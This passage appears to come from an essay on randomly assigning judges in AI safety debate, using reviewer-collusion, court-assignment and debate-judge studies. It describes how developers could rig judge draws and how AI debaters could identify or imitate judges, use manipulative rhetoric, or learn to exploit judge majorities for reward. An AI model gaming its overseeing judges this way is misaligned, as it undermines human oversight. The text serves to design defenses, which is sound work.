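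*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that penalizes assigning past co-authors to the same paper, or having two people review each other's papers when each has bid on the other's, and rewards drawing reviewers from different regions. The program handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes. It can also run twice, first to give every paper a senior reviewer and then to fill the other places. A debate panel could likewise have one seat for a specialist and others for generalists.

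Simulations also support the cap as a defense against deliberate collusion. In the model of *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), reviewers who agree to bid for each other's papers succeed with probability 0.673 without any safeguard. Forbidding two people to review each other's papers lowers this only to 0.665, while random assignment with a cap lowers it to 0.311.

The randomness also makes such deals hard to enforce. When a colluder doesn't get the partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the colluder was unlucky or never bid for it. In the model, the partners must tolerate at least seven misses before ending the deal, or bad luck will end too many honest partnerships. But if they tolerate more than five, a partner gains by cheating, so no number meets both conditions.

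### How a developer could still steer a capped draw

A cap limits each judge's chance of being assigned a debate, but not the combined chance of several judges who think alike. In a pool of 100 judges with a cap of one quarter, a developer who could set the ratings would only have to give the four highest ratings to friendly judges. One of those four would then be certain to get the debate.

The allocator should therefore rate the judges with its own tests before it sees the question. It should also ignore judges' requests for particular debates. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences with up to 10,000 participants. In the largest, a ring of 20 colluders got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion when assignment was purely random. The figure was 71% when the organisers granted 30% of the colluders' bids to review their allies' papers. A larger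 pool protected a random draw but did not offset the effect of the bids.

The allocator could also cap groups, for example by giving all the judge models from one company a combined chance of no more than one half. This only adds another linear condition. For panels, Jecmen and colleagues show how to ensure that no two reviewers from the same group get the same paper. With groups of 15 on their conference data, this did not lower the match score any further than the cap already had. The method needs groups that don't overlap. Finding the best assignment while forbidding arbitrary pairs of judges is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

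Any cap on the number of judges from one group depends on grouping the judges correctly. Two models from different companies may have been trained on much the same text, and two people with different jobs may share the same politics.

### What the debaters should know

Withholding the judge's name from the debaters removes most of what they could gain by tailoring their arguments to that judge. An honest debater still needs to know how much to explain, so the allocator should give both sides the same general description of the pool, such as "nurses and statisticians" or "adults without medical training".

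It is harder to stop the debaters from working out who the judge is. The allocator could have another model reword the judge's questions in a standard style and fix the number of rounds in advance. Rewording hides how a judge writes but not what they care about, so the allocator could also mix in questions from other members of the pool. The debaters would then spend time on questions the actual judge doesn't need answered.

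A ban on questions would conceal more, but it could also make debate less helpful to judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the researchers who ran the 2023 experiments thought debate had helped their judges, unlike those in an earlier study, partly because the judges could ask questions and keep a debate going until they were ready. That makes a ban hard to recommend, at least for human judges.

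The allocator must know the judge's identity from the start, and an outside auditor should be able to see it, so that they can check for conflicts of interest. The debaters shouldn't learn it, even right after the verdict. *The Judge Variable* (2025) trained models to imitate identified judges, using those judges' past decisions. A debater with such a model could test thousands of arguments on it before the real debate.

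The allocator can release the names when a judge leaves the pool. Until then, the public has to trust the allocator and the auditor, which is a drawback if the developer pays both.

### Removing a judge

Even a well-chosen pool will include judges who shouldn't hear a particular debate. The published list of conflicts should cover at least a judge model built by the same company as a debater, one trained on that debater's earlier verdicts, and a person with a financial interest in the answer. The allocator should decide whether a conflict exists, because if the debaters decided, the developer could use objections to remove judges it disliked.

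Like the D.C. Circuit, the allocator can exclude judges with known conflicts before the draw. In case other conflicts are discovered later, it can randomly order the whole pool instead of drawing a single name. If the first judge has a conflict, the second takes over without a new draw. The same order determines who replaces a human judge who falls ill.

A strict list could exclude some of the most capable models, since the companies that build strong debaters also build strong judges. It could also leave too few judges to meet the cap. If conflicts remove two of the four judges in the earlier example, a cap of one quarter can't be met, and the allocator has to raise it to one half or find more judges. It is better to decide in advance which to do, because otherwise someone could object to one judge to make another more likely.

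The list of conflicts shouldn't include a judge's opinions. Nearly everyone has a view about loyalty and ambition, and if a strong view counted as a conflict, the developer could object to half the pool.

### Counting reruns and publishing the log

Every debate should get a number before its judges are drawn, and its verdict should count whatever the outcome. A developer that wants several verdicts on a question can say in advance how many debates it will run, then report every verdict. If it later reruns a debate with reworded text, it should report the new run next to the original so that readers can decide whether the change was substantive.

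Some debates genuinely go wrong because a server crashes or the question contains a mistake. The allocator should resume a crashed debate with the same judge, and keep a faulty question in the log with a note explaining the fault. This will make honest developers look clumsy at times, but otherwise developers could decide which questions were faulty after seeing the verdict.

Researchers already follow similar rules when they exclude participants from experiments. Liu and colleagues registered their study of debate judges in advance and reported leaving out 31 of 400 completed submissions because the participants had failed a comprehension check on the story or had read faster than 400 words a minute. Neither reason has anything to do with which side the participant chose, and a developer that leaves verdicts out of its training data should have reasons of the same sort.

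The log should contain the pool, the caps and ratings, the question, the judge's model version, the verdict and any replacement. Outsiders could verify the draws with a committed seed. They could also look for patterns in the assignments, as *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) does for small claims courts in Brazil. If a court assigns cases at random, knowing which judge got a case shouldn't help to predict anything that was fixed beforehand, such as the age of a politician in the lawsuit. In a debate log, outsiders could check whether questions about the developer's own products went to certain judges more often than those judges' probabilities of being drawn would explain. According to the Brazilian study, the standard test can give false alarms when a court has few judges, and a small pool of debate judges would have the same problem.

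Publishing a complete log might reveal confidential questions, and it would help developers imitate the judges. The allocator could publish hashes of the entries immediately, so that nobody can alter them without detection, and publish the entries later. It can publish the ratings and caps right away, because a capped draw keeps some secrecy even when everybody knows how it works. Jecmen and colleagues point out that someone with a conference's match scores and software could work out each reviewer's probability of being assigned a paper, but not who reviewed it.

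### What a random draw can't fix

Random assignment can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. If jargon raises every judge's chance of accepting a false claim from 30% to 40%, the chance is 40% whichever judge is drawn. Liu and colleagues found that human judges were swayed by rhetoric that included extra length, technical language and logical fallacies. They kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI models, so their result shows what a deliberate manipulator might achieve rather than what happens in an average debate.

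Limiting what the debaters may say would help more. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* suggests training AI debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. But the mediator would then partly decide the debate, so choosing the mediator would require as much care as choosing the judge.

On questions about values, the answer can depend on which judge is drawn even if no judge makes a mistake. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares pairs of similar cases in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court. When the same judge heard both cases, most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of the pairs. When different judges heard them, the decisions matched only slightly more often than they would by chance. Some of the differences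 may have been justified, since the paired cases were not identical. Even so, whether a defendant was released seems to have depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

Suppose six of the ten judges in a pool value ambition and four value loyalty. If one judge is drawn at random, Eve has a 60% chance of an interview, and another candidate with the same résumé might get the opposite answer. Letting all ten vote would treat both candidates alike, but the result would then depend on who chose the pool.

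Training makes this worse. If a model debates such questions thousands of times before randomly drawn judges, arguing for ambition wins 60% of the time. A model that learns to maximise its reward will therefore argue for ambition every time, even though 40% of the judges favour loyalty. The developer could exclude these questions from the reward and report how the judges split, so that the people responsible for hiring can decide which quality they want.
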